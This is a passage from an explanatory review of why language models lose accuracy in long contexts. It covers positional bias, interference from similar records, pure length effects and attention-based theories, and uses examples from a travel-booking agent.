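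Choosing from a short list can produce a different bias. Li and colleagues also gave their models multiple-choice questions and moved the correct answer between options A and D. Models generally did best when it came first. When prompted to think step by step, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, although its gap on the Chinese document questions was only 2.7. An agent booking a flight has to find the records and then choose between them, so a good result on finding documents doesn't show that it will choose well.

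These experiments all control where the right answer goes. In ordinary use, a search system decides the order, and it often returns several misleading passages along with the right one. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, compared the two situations, using four open models and questions from three public datasets. ("RAG", or retrieval-augmented generation, means searching a collection of documents and adding the best matches to the context.)

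The researchers first measured how misleading each passage was. They gave a model the question with one passage that didn't contain the answer, and told it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if it couldn't answer from the passage. A passage counted as a hard distractor if the probability that the model would answer anyway was above 80%, and as a weak one if it was below 20%.

With one relevant passage among four weak distractors, Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy ranged from 79.0% to 82.7% depending on where the relevant passage was placed. Replacing one weak distractor with a hard one lowered accuracy by about six points on average when the hard one was third, and by about seven when it was last. Both drops are larger than the 3.7-point gap between the best and worst positions for the relevant passage. Hard distractors were also more misleading at the start and end of the list, so placing a passage there makes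 a model more likely to use it, whether or not it is relevant.

With real search results, position hardly mattered. When the system searched by meaning rather than by matching words, more than 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor in the top ten passages. Cuconasu and colleagues tried several ways of ordering the top five, including putting the highest-ranked passages where the model had done best in the controlled test. None was significantly better than a random order. They explain that moving the highest-ranked passages to the best positions also moves the most misleading ones there, so the two effects cancel out. A list of sixty similar flights could have the same problem, since any part of the list may contain a wrong record that is easily mistaken for the right one.

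### The same position among different neighbours

*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) varied position, length and surrounding text in the same experiment. The model had to solve a primary-school maths problem placed at the end or in the middle of the context. The rest of the context was unrelated prose, other maths problems with worked solutions, or other maths problems without answers. The contexts were about 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens long, and each combination was tested with 50 problems.

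These are the results for the five older models at 64,000 tokens (slightly less for DeepSeek-V3.2):

| Model | Unrelated prose, end | Unrelated prose, middle | Unanswered problems, end | Unanswered problems, middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 98% | 100% | 98% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98% | 96% | 98% | 76% |
| Kimi k2.5 | 98% | 96% | 96% | 60% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 86% | 72% | 82% | 34% |
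| Qwen 2.5 7B | 90% | 58% | 92% | 4% |

For the first three models, the damage came from the combination of a middle position and similar surrounding problems. A long context or a middle position alone did little harm. MiMo-v2-Flash solved every problem in the middle of unrelated prose but almost none in the middle of similar problems, at the same length and position. It solved 98% when the similar problems all came before the one it had to solve. Qwen 2.5 7B, however, lost 32 points in the middle even among unrelated prose.

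Four newer models from the same companies still had trouble when the target problem was surrounded by other unanswered problems. At 64,000 tokens, moving the target to the middle lowered accuracy from 100% to 82% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from 98% to 64% for Kimi-K2.6, from 100% to 50% for GLM-5.1, and from 84% to 30% for MiMo-V2.5-Pro. Accuracy had already fallen by 20 to 56 percentage points at 8,000 tokens, so length wasn't the main cause.

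The wrong answers suggest a mix-up. Among the older models, 76% of wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to a surrounding problem, compared with 22% at the end. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the matches at the end to coincidence, because many of the answers are small whole numbers. A test that counted only right answers, as the 2023 study did, would not have shown this pattern.

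With only 50 problems per combination, smaller differences are unreliable. In a second sample, DeepSeek-V3.2's score in the middle was 90% instead of 76%. The much larger drops for MiMo-v2-Flash and Qwen 2.5 7B remained.

A bigger difficulty is that the researchers moved the question itself, not a record needed to answer it. In a context full of unanswered problems, a model may solve the wrong one because it can't identify the one the user wants solved. Two results fit this explanation. When every surrounding problem came with a worked solution, three of the four newer models lost no more than four points in the middle, even at 64,000 tokens. In a test at 8,000 tokens, adding a second copy of the problem at the end brought all nine models back to within four points of their usual accuracy there. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate a position effect from this kind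 of distraction. An agent usually gets the user's request separately from the flight records, so it may pick the wrong flight even when the request is clear.

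## Experiments that add similar items

Researchers can measure interference by keeping the right answer easy to find and adding similar items that could be confused with it. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) did this with values that change over time, as prices and sensor readings do. In their blood-pressure example, a patient's log shows 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge. The current value is 125, but the older readings have the same label and could easily be mistaken for it. Psychologists use the term "proactive interference" for cases where older information disrupts a person's memory of newer information.

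### Forty-six values that keep changing

The test list has 46 keys, which are categories such as "visual art", "tools" and "landform". Each key gets a new value between 3 and 400 times, always a word from its category, and the updates for different keys are in random order. The model must give the last value of every key. The prompt names the keys both before and after the list, a change that made every model nearly perfect in the 2023 lookup experiments.

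It wasn't enough here. Accuracy, the share of last values that the model got right, fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of updates:

accuracy ≈ *a* − *b* log₂(updates per key)

Each doubling of the updates therefore lowered accuracy by about the same number of points, *b*. A model whose accuracy fell steadily from 100% with 3 updates to zero with 400 would lose about 14 points per doubling. Medium-sized and large models started at 100%. With 400 updates, the large models were still fairly accurate, but all except one of the medium-sized models had dropped to zero.

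The decline was gradual only when the updates were shuffled. When they came in a regular sequence, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a threshold that varied by model, then collapsed. Search tools often return sorted results, so an agent might make very few errors until a list exceeds its threshold.

This experiment doesn't separate similarity from length, because the list grows from 138 entries to 18,400 as the updates increase.

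### The same list with more questions

Wang and Sun next kept the list the same and varied how many keys they asked about, from 1 to 46. All 46 keys had either 125 or 350 updates each, and the model had to report the last value of each key it was asked about. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick got nearly 100% right when asked about two keys and less than 5% when asked about all 46. The list was equally long in both cases, so its length can't explain the drop.

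The number of similar entries didn't change either, though. Even when Maverick had to report only two keys, each had at least 124 outdated values in the list, and the model still found the current ones. The outdated values caused errors only when the model had to keep many keys apart in one answer. Writing a travel plan is more like that than like answering a single question, because a plan combines many details from different records. Wang and Sun suggest tracking fewer keys at once.

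Another version of the test gives better evidence against length as the cause of the errors. Its list contained only updates to the keys that the model had to report. With two keys and 125 updates each, that list had 250 entries instead of 5,750, but accuracy was nearly the same in both versions.

The researchers also made the values longer by joining several words, with 20 updates per key. With ten words per value, every model's accuracy was below 40%. They interpret this as another form of interference, but longer values are also harder to copy exactly, so some of the loss may not be caused by competing values.

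### From outdated values to invented ones

With few updates, most wrong answers were values that the same key had held shortly before its last one. With more updates, the wrong answers came from much earlier in the list, and a few appeared nowhere in it. With the most updates, many answers appeared nowhere in the list, and a large share of the other errors came from each key's first few values.

The errors began as information confusion and increasingly became fabrication. An invented flight number in a travel plan could therefore come from either too many similar flights or a missing search. The pattern is also hard to explain by position alone, because the right value was always the most recent one for its key.

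Wang and Sun scored each model by the area under its accuracy curve, with the number of updates on a logarithmic scale. Among 30 open models, larger ones scored higher (*p* = 0.005), but a longer context window made no significant difference (*p* = 0.886). Size and window length together explained only 26% of the variation in scores.

That analysis left out reasoning models, which took more than 200 seconds per task and mostly failed to finish. In a separate comparison of four reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts, reasoning helped in only one pair. The reasoning versions could handle no more than about 100 updates before running out of room for output. Wang and Sun finished testing in May 2025, so these results are weak evidence about the reasoning models of late 2026.

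### Telling a model to forget

Wang and Sun tried telling the model which values were out of date. After most of a key's old values, they inserted an instruction to forget all previous updates to that key. With 100 updates, this raised accuracy by less than ten points. The wrong answers clustered around the values just before the instruction, as if it had drawn attention to them.

Another prompt included an instruction to work out where in the list the answers would be. The models correctly replied that the answers were at the end, but were no more accurate at finding them.

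Only a staged conversation helped much. The researchers interrupted the list 120 updates before the end with a fake exchange in which a user asks for the current values and an assistant gives made-up ones. The user then announces a new list, which contains the remaining updates. With this interruption, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates per key as it normally did at 30 to 45. However, the interruption works by getting the model to disregard everything before it, which would be a problem for an agent that has to combine an earlier flight search with a later hotel search. The made-up values could also cause errors.

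### Three hundred records with different neighbours

An agent comparing flights usually has many different records, not many versions of one record. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*. Each prompt had 300 records and about 20,000 tokens. One record answered a question such as "What is Stannis Baratheon's castle?" (he is a character in a fantasy series). The researchers padded the records to equal length and placed the correct one equally often at the beginning, middle and end.

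They then varied the other 299 records. These are the shares of correct answers, with the number of completed calls:

| Other records | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Notes on unrelated objects | 100% of 51 | 100% of 60 |
| Other kinds of facts from the same fictional world | 100% of 36 | 100% of 60 |
| Same sentence about different characters | 88.9% of 36 | 96.7% of 60 |
| Same sentence about characters with the same surname | 100% of 32 | 98.3% of 60 |

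Claude's drop to 88.9% is the only statistically significant one. It fits interference well, because the number of records and the length of the text barely changed. But it amounts to four wrong answers, and more than a third of Claude's calls failed because of rate limits and timeouts. If harder prompts failed more often, the completed calls would overstate the model's accuracy. A third model, Gemma 3 12B, completed only 72 of 1,840 calls, too few to say much about it.

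The surname result is puzzling because those records also used the same sentence, so they resembled the right record more closely and should have been at least as confusing. Ghaffari and colleagues suggest that the first names still told the characters apart, but the characters in the third row had different names too. Chance is a simpler explanation. If Claude's four errors had been distributed at random among the 68 calls in the last two rows, all four would have been in the third row about 7% of the time.

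The researchers also asked for the identifier of the record that contained the answer. GPT-4.1 always gave the right one, even in the three cases where its answer was wrong. Three errors are too few to show whether the wrong values came from neighbouring records or were made up. Claude cited the right record in 88.9% of calls in the third row, the same as its accuracy, which suggests that its errors came from picking the wrong record. An agent could make either kind of mistake with a flight, but asking it to cite its source would expose only the mistake of picking the wrong record.

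In a smaller test, GPT-4o had to find a fact in text from a novel, among several decoy sentences that gave different values in similar wording. It answered correctly in all ten trials with 100 surrounding sentences, and in eight out of ten at each of 300, 500 and 1,000 sentences. All six wrong answers were values from the decoys. This is clear evidence of information confusion, although ten trials per length are too few to show how it grows with length.

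### Decoys with nothing to tell them apart

Ghaffari and colleagues' most dramatic result comes from Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. One sentence gave a secret code, and the model had to find it among 50 other sentences. The researchers replaced some of the other sentences with decoys and ran 15 trials at each level. The last column gives the accuracy of a random guess among the true sentence and the decoys:

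| Decoys | Correct answers | Random guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 7% | 17% |
| 10 | 13% | 9% |
| 20 | 7% | 5% |
| 50 | 0% | 2% |

The decoys were worded exactly like the true sentence except for the number, so nothing in the text marked the right code. With *k* decoys, even a reader who understood everything perfectly would be right only once in *k* + 1 tries. One decoy seems to cut accuracy by a third, and two by two-thirds, but the experiment mostly measures the effect of asking an ambiguous question, like the request to email one of several Alexes.

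A more informative variation gave the decoys a different label, such as "backup code", so that the question had a clear answer. Gemma-3-4B was right every time with 20, 50 or 100 surrounding sentences. It also made no errors with up to 400 unrelated sentences, or about 5,400 tokens. In short texts, one distinguishing label was therefore enough even for a small model. A date could similarly distinguish flight records if the request mentions it and the record shows it clearly.

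### Asking for the second poem about tapirs

AI companies test for similar confusion with multi-round co-reference resolution, or MRCR. Google DeepMind researchers introduced this test in *Michelangelo* (2024), and OpenAI released its own version in 2025. The model reads a long artificial conversation in which a user makes the same request several times. It then has to reproduce one of the replies, given a prompt such as "Return the 2nd poem about tapirs" (LLM Stats, *OpenAI-MRCR*). The hardest common version has eight identical requests.

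Unlike the secret codes, each poem has a clear identity, but the model has to count to find it, so MRCR tests counting as well as resistance to interference. The score measures how closely the reply matches the right text (Arjmandi, 2026, *Distractor-Aware Truncation*), so a wrong poem that shares some wording with the right one can earn partial credit.

Scores on this test rose sharply during 2026. The vendor blog CodingFleet reports scores of 74.0% for GPT-5.5 and 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 with eight requests and a million tokens. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on those of 512,000 to a million, according to the software developer Simon Willison. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) warns against comparing MRCR scores from different sources, partly because OpenAI runs its models with a very high reasoning setting. The scores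 are therefore a poor way to rank companies, but they show that a leading model can now tell eight near-identical requests apart in a very long context.

This test is harder than finding unrelated snippets in a sitcom script, because the model can confuse similar items with each other. But the model still has to find only one item at a time. Llama 4 Maverick did well with two keys and badly with 46, so a high MRCR score doesn't guarantee a correct travel plan.

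In GraphWalks, another OpenAI test, the model reads something more like a flight table, a long list of connections between randomly named points, all in the same format. According to Agentpedia, which quotes Anthropic's own figures, Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 at a million tokens when it had to find the points that lead directly to a given one. When it had to follow connections outward step by step, it scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. Looking up records in a uniform list therefore seems easier than using one record to find the next, as an agent does when a flight's arrival date determines which hotel night to book.

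### One distractor in a growing text

The phrase "context rot", which Anthropic also uses, is the title of a report that Chroma published in July 2025. Chroma sells software for searching documents, so it benefits if customers believe that models handle long contexts badly. But it also published the report's code, which lets others check the results.

In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber tested 18 models on questions about a sentence hidden in essays or research papers. One question was "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?", and the answer was to write every week. They then added up to four distractors, such as advice from a college professor or a high school classmate. Each distractor either differed from the answer in a detail the question mentioned or said the writer had since changed their mind.

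One distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. The same distractors did more damage as the text got longer. Length and similarity therefore seem to worsen each other's effects, which a study that varies only one of them would not show. In a related test without added distractors, the researchers tried 11 positions for the hidden sentence and found no notable differences.

When they failed, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 often replied that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. For an agent that books travel, finding no answer is much less harmful, because a missing flight is easier to notice than a wrong flight number.

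Accuracy also fell faster with length when the question and the answer were less similar in meaning. This matters for requests such as "the cheapest flight home", because the record for F2210 contains neither "cheapest" nor "home".

Results were less clear when the researchers varied how well the hidden sentence blended in with the surrounding text. Models found sentences about research more easily than sentences about writing when these were hidden in essays, but the topic made little difference in research papers. Surrounding text on the same subject apparently does not always interfere, and two topics are too few to show when it does.

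### Length with nothing to confuse

If length harms performance even without similar items in the context, models should do worse even when the extra text is blank. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested this by putting filler between a problem and the final question about it. They used maths problems, multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and a task that involved adding three numbers from a list of 50. They separately checked whether models could recite the problem word for word.

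Llama 3.1 8B could recite 970 out of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly when essays extended the text to 30,000 tokens. Its accuracy on the problems still fell by 24.2%. In another test, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the filler altogether. The model then had the same information as in the short version, but with a gap between the problem and the question. These are the results without a gap and with one of 30,000 tokens:

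| Task | Llama, no gap | Llama, gap | Mistral 7B, no gap | Mistral 7B, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 3 of 50 numbers | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| Maths problems | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Multiple choice | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

Similar text can't have caused these losses, because the model couldn't read the filler. Distance between the problem and the question may be one cause, but it isn't the only one, because accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral when the researchers filled the start of the context with spaces and kept the problem next to the question. Du and colleagues link the losses to training, in which models see some positions much more often than others.

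In the addition task, the model has to pick three numbers by name from 50 similar items. Some of Llama's large drop could therefore come from mix-ups that the gap made more likely. The researchers counted only correct totals, so the results don't show whether the model used the wrong numbers or added the right ones incorrectly.

Larger commercial models lost much less accuracy. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still solved every addition problem. GPT-4o's accuracy on maths problems fell from 87.8% to 80.8%, while Gemini's rose by 6.2 points. Length alone can reduce accuracy, but the strongest evidence comes from two small models that were already old in 2025.

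Du and colleagues also tried having the model copy out the relevant text, then solve the problem in a fresh prompt that contained only the copy. With 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy on maths problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to four points on a separate set of document questions. They acknowledge that the method depends on copying the right text. If an agent copied F2113 as the return flight, the error would be harder to correct because the fresh prompt would not contain the correct flight, F2210.

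### Removing text but keeping the rivals

Arjmandi approached the problem from the other direction, by shortening long contexts to a quarter of their length. One method cut out the middle, whatever it contained. The other kept everything needed for the answer and removed only the rest. On BABILong, a test that hides simple facts about people's movements in passages from books, the two methods gave opposite impressions:

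| Model | Full text | Change after cutting the middle | Change after cutting only filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6% | −13.8 points | +8.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | −17.5 points | +10.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.7% | −43.3 points | +0.8 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.1% | −61.3 points | +1.7 points |

Cutting the middle removed at least one of the facts in more than 99% of cases, so those scores mainly reflect missing facts. The last column is a better test of length because all the facts stayed in the text, including those about the wrong people and places, so the number of competing facts didn't change. Removing filler helped the two weaker models but made no significant difference to the stronger ones. However, these texts were fairly short, with a median of about 7,000 tokens, and some had no filler to remove.

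The MRCR results also suggest that length is not the main difficulty, since shortening the conversations did not improve the larger models' scores. Arjmandi cut the conversations to a quarter of their length but kept all the identical requests and their replies. Sonnet 4.6's score fell by 11.2 points, perhaps because the removed parts had provided useful context. Opus 4.7's score fell by 6.0 points and Haiku 4.5's rose by 19.8, but neither change was significant with only 50 conversations.

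In GraphWalks, removing similar lines didn't significantly change any model's score, which complicates the case for similarity. The removed lines listed connections that the model didn't need, in exactly the same format as those it did. But the points have random names, which makes the lines easy to tell apart despite their common format. In Wang and Sun's test, by contrast, the wrong answers had the same key as the right one.

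These results are also relevant to the TravelPlanner trial, in which Chen and colleagues removed both unsuitable records and unneeded columns. Their planner, GPT-3.5-Turbo, is weak by current standards, and the shorter text alone may well have helped it. For a stronger model, removing unsuitable flights would probably help more than removing phone numbers, especially if the remaining flights differ in something the request mentions.

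## What theory and model internals suggest

The experiments so far changed a model's input and scored its output. They show that similar records cause errors, but not how a model picks the wrong one. With open models, whose parameters anyone can download, researchers can also inspect and change the values a model computes as it runs.

A language model is a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each token has a state, a long list of numbers that every layer updates, partly by using attention to bring in information from earlier tokens. The model predicts the next token from the last token's state after the final layer. To answer a question about a flight, it therefore has to move information from the flight's record to that last token.

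### Three ways to find what Ann loves

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, investigated what information a model uses to retrieve an answer. In their basic example, the text is "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and the question is "Who loves pie?" Earlier research had mostly pointed to a positional mechanism, in which the model locates "pie" in the second clause and then retrieves the person from that clause. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found two more mechanisms.

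The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question to find the item paired with it. Suppose the context contains "Ann loves pie". The mechanism can answer "What does Ann love?" because "pie" comes after "Ann", so the model's internal state at "pie" can hold a trace of the name. It can't answer "Who loves pie?" because attention doesn't reach later words, so the state at "Ann" can't hold a trace of "pie".

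The reflexive mechanism covers that case. The token "Ann" produces a pointer to itself, and the model copies that pointer to "pie". When the question mentions "pie", the model retrieves the pointer and follows it back to "Ann". In the Denver example, if the price comes after the flight number, the lexical mechanism would suit "What does F2210 cost?" and the reflexive one would suit "Which flight costs $109?"

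Normally all three lead to the same answer, so accuracy alone can't reveal which one a model uses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated them by swapping states between two texts. In the first text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They ran the model on the second text, copied the last token's state at a chosen layer, and pasted it into the run on the first text. The model's answer then depends on what the copied state contains:

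| Content of the copied state | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|
| "The second group" (positional) | jam |
| "The item that goes with Ann" (lexical) | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" (reflexive) | pie |
| Nothing that affects the answer | tea |

An answer of "pie" could also mean that the state already contained the answer itself. To check, the researchers changed Ann's "pie" to "cod", which isn't in the first text. The model didn't answer "cod", so the state must have held a pointer that had no match in the first text. When they copied the state from one layer higher, the model did answer "cod", because by that layer it had retrieved the word.

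### The middle of a list of twenty

The study covered nine models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Two of them did all ten kinds of task. One task used Python dictionaries of names and countries, which look much like the JSON a flight search returns.

With 20 groups in the text, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone when it pointed to the first or last group. When it pointed to a middle group, it accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour of Gemma 2 2B, the model the researchers examined most closely. The other two mechanisms accounted for much of the rest. When none of the three predicted the answer, it usually came from a group near the one the positional mechanism pointed to. The model's states for the first and last groups were easy to tell apart, while those for the middle groups overlapped, and the overlap grew with the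 number of groups.

The 20% figure doesn't measure accuracy, because the swap makes the three mechanisms point to different groups, which they don't do in ordinary text. When the researchers made two of them point to the same group, the model consistently gave the right item, and in one test without swapping it answered 98% of questions correctly. A model can therefore track position imprecisely in the middle of a list and still answer well, as long as the words in the question lead to the right group.

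Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula that gives each group *i* a score:

score(*i*) = *w*₁ · bell(*i*; *P*, σ) + *w*₂ · [*i* = *L*] + *w*₃ · [*i* = *R*]

The positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to groups *P*, *L* and *R* respectively. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive mechanisms each favour exactly one group. The positional mechanism favours *P* and the groups near it, following a bell curve centred on *P* whose width σ is larger in the middle of the list than at the ends.

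The researchers fitted the weights to the results of swaps in Gemma 2 2B, then compared the formula's probabilities with the model's own on held-out cases. The agreement was 95%, on a scale where 100% means identical probabilities. A formula with only an exact positional pointer reached 44%, below the 50% from giving every group the same probability. Keeping all three mechanisms but replacing the bell curve with an exact pointer gave 85%, so the blur is part of how the model behaves.

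They also tested the effect of text length separately from the number of groups. When they padded shorter lists with neutral sentences to the length of a 20-group list, the results stayed close to those for the unpadded lists, so the number of groups mattered more than length. With 10,000 tokens of padding, about as much text as the average TravelPlanner request supplies, the lexical mechanism did weaken and the model relied more on position, but at that length the positional information for the first half of the list, apart from the first group, had almost disappeared. The researchers suggest that this combination might explain the "lost in the middle" effect.

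### From a blurred position to a wrong flight

The same findings could link the position effect to information confusion. In a further test, Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed the item that the lexical or reflexive mechanism pointed to. The model then relied on position, and its answers scattered around the place the positional mechanism indicated.

A request for "the cheapest flight home" may leave an agent in a similar situation, because its wording doesn't identify the F2210 record. If the model compares the prices and then tracks the cheapest flight mainly by its position in the list, it could take the flight number or date from a neighbouring record. This would happen more often in the middle of a list, and more often with sixty flights than with six.

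Extending these findings from short templated sentences to travel agents is an inference. In the experiments, the question always named something in the right group, each group had only two or three items, and the model gave a single answer instead of writing a plan. Behavioural results give the idea mixed support. In Wang and Sun's lists of changing values, most early errors were values from shortly before the right one, which fits the idea of a blurred position. But in the list-rewriting task of *Right Values, Wrong Places*, whether two records were adjacent made little difference to whether one replaced the other.

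### Competition for attention

A model can also choose a wrong record because that record looks more relevant than the right one, wherever it appears in the context. Ghaffari and colleagues measured this competition between records from models' outputs, in tests with 300 records and with secret codes, and also proved a theorem about it.

In their simplified model, each item in the context gets a score for how well it matches what the model is looking for. The right item has a score *S*, which is never higher than a fixed limit γ. Each of *N* distractors has a score *Z*, drawn independently from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. An operation called softmax turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1:

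share of the right item = *e*^(*S*/τ) / (*e*^(*S*/τ) + *e*^(*Z*₁/τ) + … + *e*^(*Z*ₙ/τ))

The constant τ determines how strongly the highest scores dominate. Because the scores are exponents, a single distractor with a high score can receive most of the attention, even if all the others have low scores.

The theorem assumes that the model needs to give the right item at least a share ρ of its attention. Below that, it answers correctly with a probability of at most *a*₀, for instance by guessing. One distractor is enough to push the right item below ρ if its score exceeds this threshold:

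*b* = γ + τ ln((1 − ρ)/ρ)

If ρ is one half, the logarithm is zero and *b* equals γ, so the right item fails as soon as any distractor scores higher than its limit. The probability that one distractor stays below the threshold is Φ(*b*/σ), where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations. All *N* of them have to stay below it, which gives the bound:

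accuracy ≤ *a*₀ + (1 − *a*₀) · Φ(*b*/σ)^*N*

Suppose the threshold is three standard deviations above the mean distractor score. Each distractor then has only about a 1 in 740 chance of exceeding it, but the chances add up:

| Distractors (*N*) | Φ(3)^*N* |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.97 |
| 300 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.26 |

These are the highest accuracies the model could reach if it never guesses correctly. If it guessed correctly 10% of the time, the limit for 1,000 distractors would be 33%.

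For the model to stay accurate, the right item's margin must grow with the highest distractor score. The chance that a normally distributed score lies more than *z* standard deviations above the mean shrinks roughly as *e*^(−*z*²/2). The highest of *N* distractor scores is therefore near the *z* where *N* · *e*^(−*z*²/2) = 1, or *z* = √(2 ln *N*), so the margin must grow as the square root of log *N*.

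That growth is very slow. Raising the threshold from three standard deviations to four brings the factor for 1,000 distractors back to 0.97, the same as for 20 distractors with a threshold of three. A fixed margin eventually fails as distractors are added, but a modest improvement in how well the right record stands out can offset a fiftyfold increase in their number. A distinguishing date or label might provide that improvement, as the label "backup code" did in the secret-code test.

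*N* also counts only the distractors that compete. Fifty more flights on the same route could add fifty to it, but several hundred pages of museum opening hours would add almost nothing. The theorem therefore describes interference better than the effect of length. It applies to the "lost in the middle" effect only if position changes the scores.

### How well the assumptions hold

Ghaffari and colleagues checked their assumptions in two small open models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3-8B. They hid a sentence with a secret code among 20, 50 or 100 unrelated sentences and measured how much attention each sentence received just before the model answered. They couldn't recover the scores for whole sentences, so they used the logarithm of that attention instead.

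Gemma's scores failed the tests for a normal distribution at every length, and both models had more extreme scores than a normal distribution would produce. The scores showed no clear sign of dependence on one another in either model with texts of 20 sentences, but they did in Llama with 50 sentences and in both models with 100.

The highest scores were still fairly close to the prediction, apart from Gemma's with 50 sentences. The table gives them in standard deviations, with the average maximum for a true normal distribution added for comparison:

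| Sentences | Prediction, √(2 ln *N*) | True normal distribution | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The match is partly a coincidence. The square-root formula is an approximation for very large *N* and gives values that are too high for lists this short, but the models' extreme scores happen to be high enough to make up the difference. If records in a real flight list behave the same way, wrong records compete more strongly with the right one than the theorem assumes, and the worked factors above are too optimistic.

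Gemma also answered correctly in all 30 of these trials, even though the unrelated sentences produced some unusually high scores. The researchers didn't repeat the attention measurements with near-identical sentences, for which the theorem matters most.

The theorem doesn't fit their GPT-4o results very closely either. The best-fitting curve had a floor of 78%, far above what guessing among several decoys would give, and accuracy stopped falling after 300 sentences. That plateau would make sense if almost all the competition came from the decoys rather than from the ordinary sentences in the novel.

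### Is the U built into the design?

Blurred positions and competing scores don't explain why the start and end of a context have an advantage. Some researchers trace this U shape to the design of the transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, and others to training.

The design explanation starts with causal masking, the rule that a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Take three tokens, each of which divides its attention equally among the tokens it can see. After one layer, the third token's state is an equal mixture of all three. The next layer averages the three tokens' states again, but the second token's state is now half first token, so the third token's state becomes 61% first token, 28% second and 11% third. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that in a network with only attention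 layers and bounded weights, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added.

Positional encoding, which gives the model information about the distance between tokens, has the opposite effect because it usually favours nearby tokens. For one common type, Wu and colleagues showed that the two effects together produce a single peak of influence, *t*/(*e*^*m* − 1) tokens back, where *t* is the depth of the network and *m* is the strength of the preference for nearby tokens. With a depth of 30 and *m* at 0.1, the peak would be about 285 tokens back. The U-shaped pattern has two peaks, so something else must favour the end of the context.

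That could be the residual connections, which add each layer's result to a token's existing state instead of replacing it. The last tokens then keep more of their own information. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, treat each layer as a weighted mixture:

new state = (1 − λ) · old state + λ · what attention brings in

They measured λ at each layer of ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters and used it to predict how much each token in a text influences the next word. They then compared these predictions with the effect of tiny changes to each input token. The average error was 0.09 on a scale where 1 means all the influence is at the wrong end of the text. A calculation without residual connections had an average error of 0.62. The measured influence profiles were often U-shaped. However, the main tests used texts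 of only 256 tokens, and they left the link between influence and retrieval accuracy to future work.

### Before any training

Because Herasimchyk and colleagues took λ from trained models, their results can't show that the design alone is responsible. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, examined networks with random parameters instead. An untrained network spreads its attention almost evenly over earlier tokens, as in the three-token example. In a long text, the influence of a token that lies a fraction *x* of the way through is then as follows for *H* layers without residual connections:

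influence(*x*) = (ln(1/*x*))^(*H*−1) / (*H* − 1)!

With two layers, the influence is 4.6 for a token 1% of the way through, 0.69 halfway and zero at the end. Residual connections add a spike at the last token, which completes the U shape. An untrained 24-layer version of Qwen2-0.5B had almost exactly the predicted profile over 2,048 tokens, and removing its positional encoding made hardly any difference. In the trained version, the most influential positions had about 1,000 times as much influence as the least influential, up from about 100 times before training.

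This is good evidence that some positions have more influence than others before training. It is weaker evidence about finding records, because the spike at the end covers only the last token. In an agent's context, that token is more likely to belong to an instruction or a formatting marker than to a flight record. Chowdhury found that training spread the advantage at the end over the last 10 to 15% of the text. So a record near the end seems to benefit only after training, even if the advantage at the start exists before it. Chowdhury also makes clear that influence does not directly measure retrieval accuracy.

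In *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, Huan and Yuan (2026) find that causal masking can favour early tokens and residual connections can favour those at the end, but that neither alone guarantees a U-shaped curve. This is compatible with Chowdhury's formula, which needs both, but it gives less support to Chowdhury's description of the effect as a "structural inevitability".

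### Learning to favour the ends

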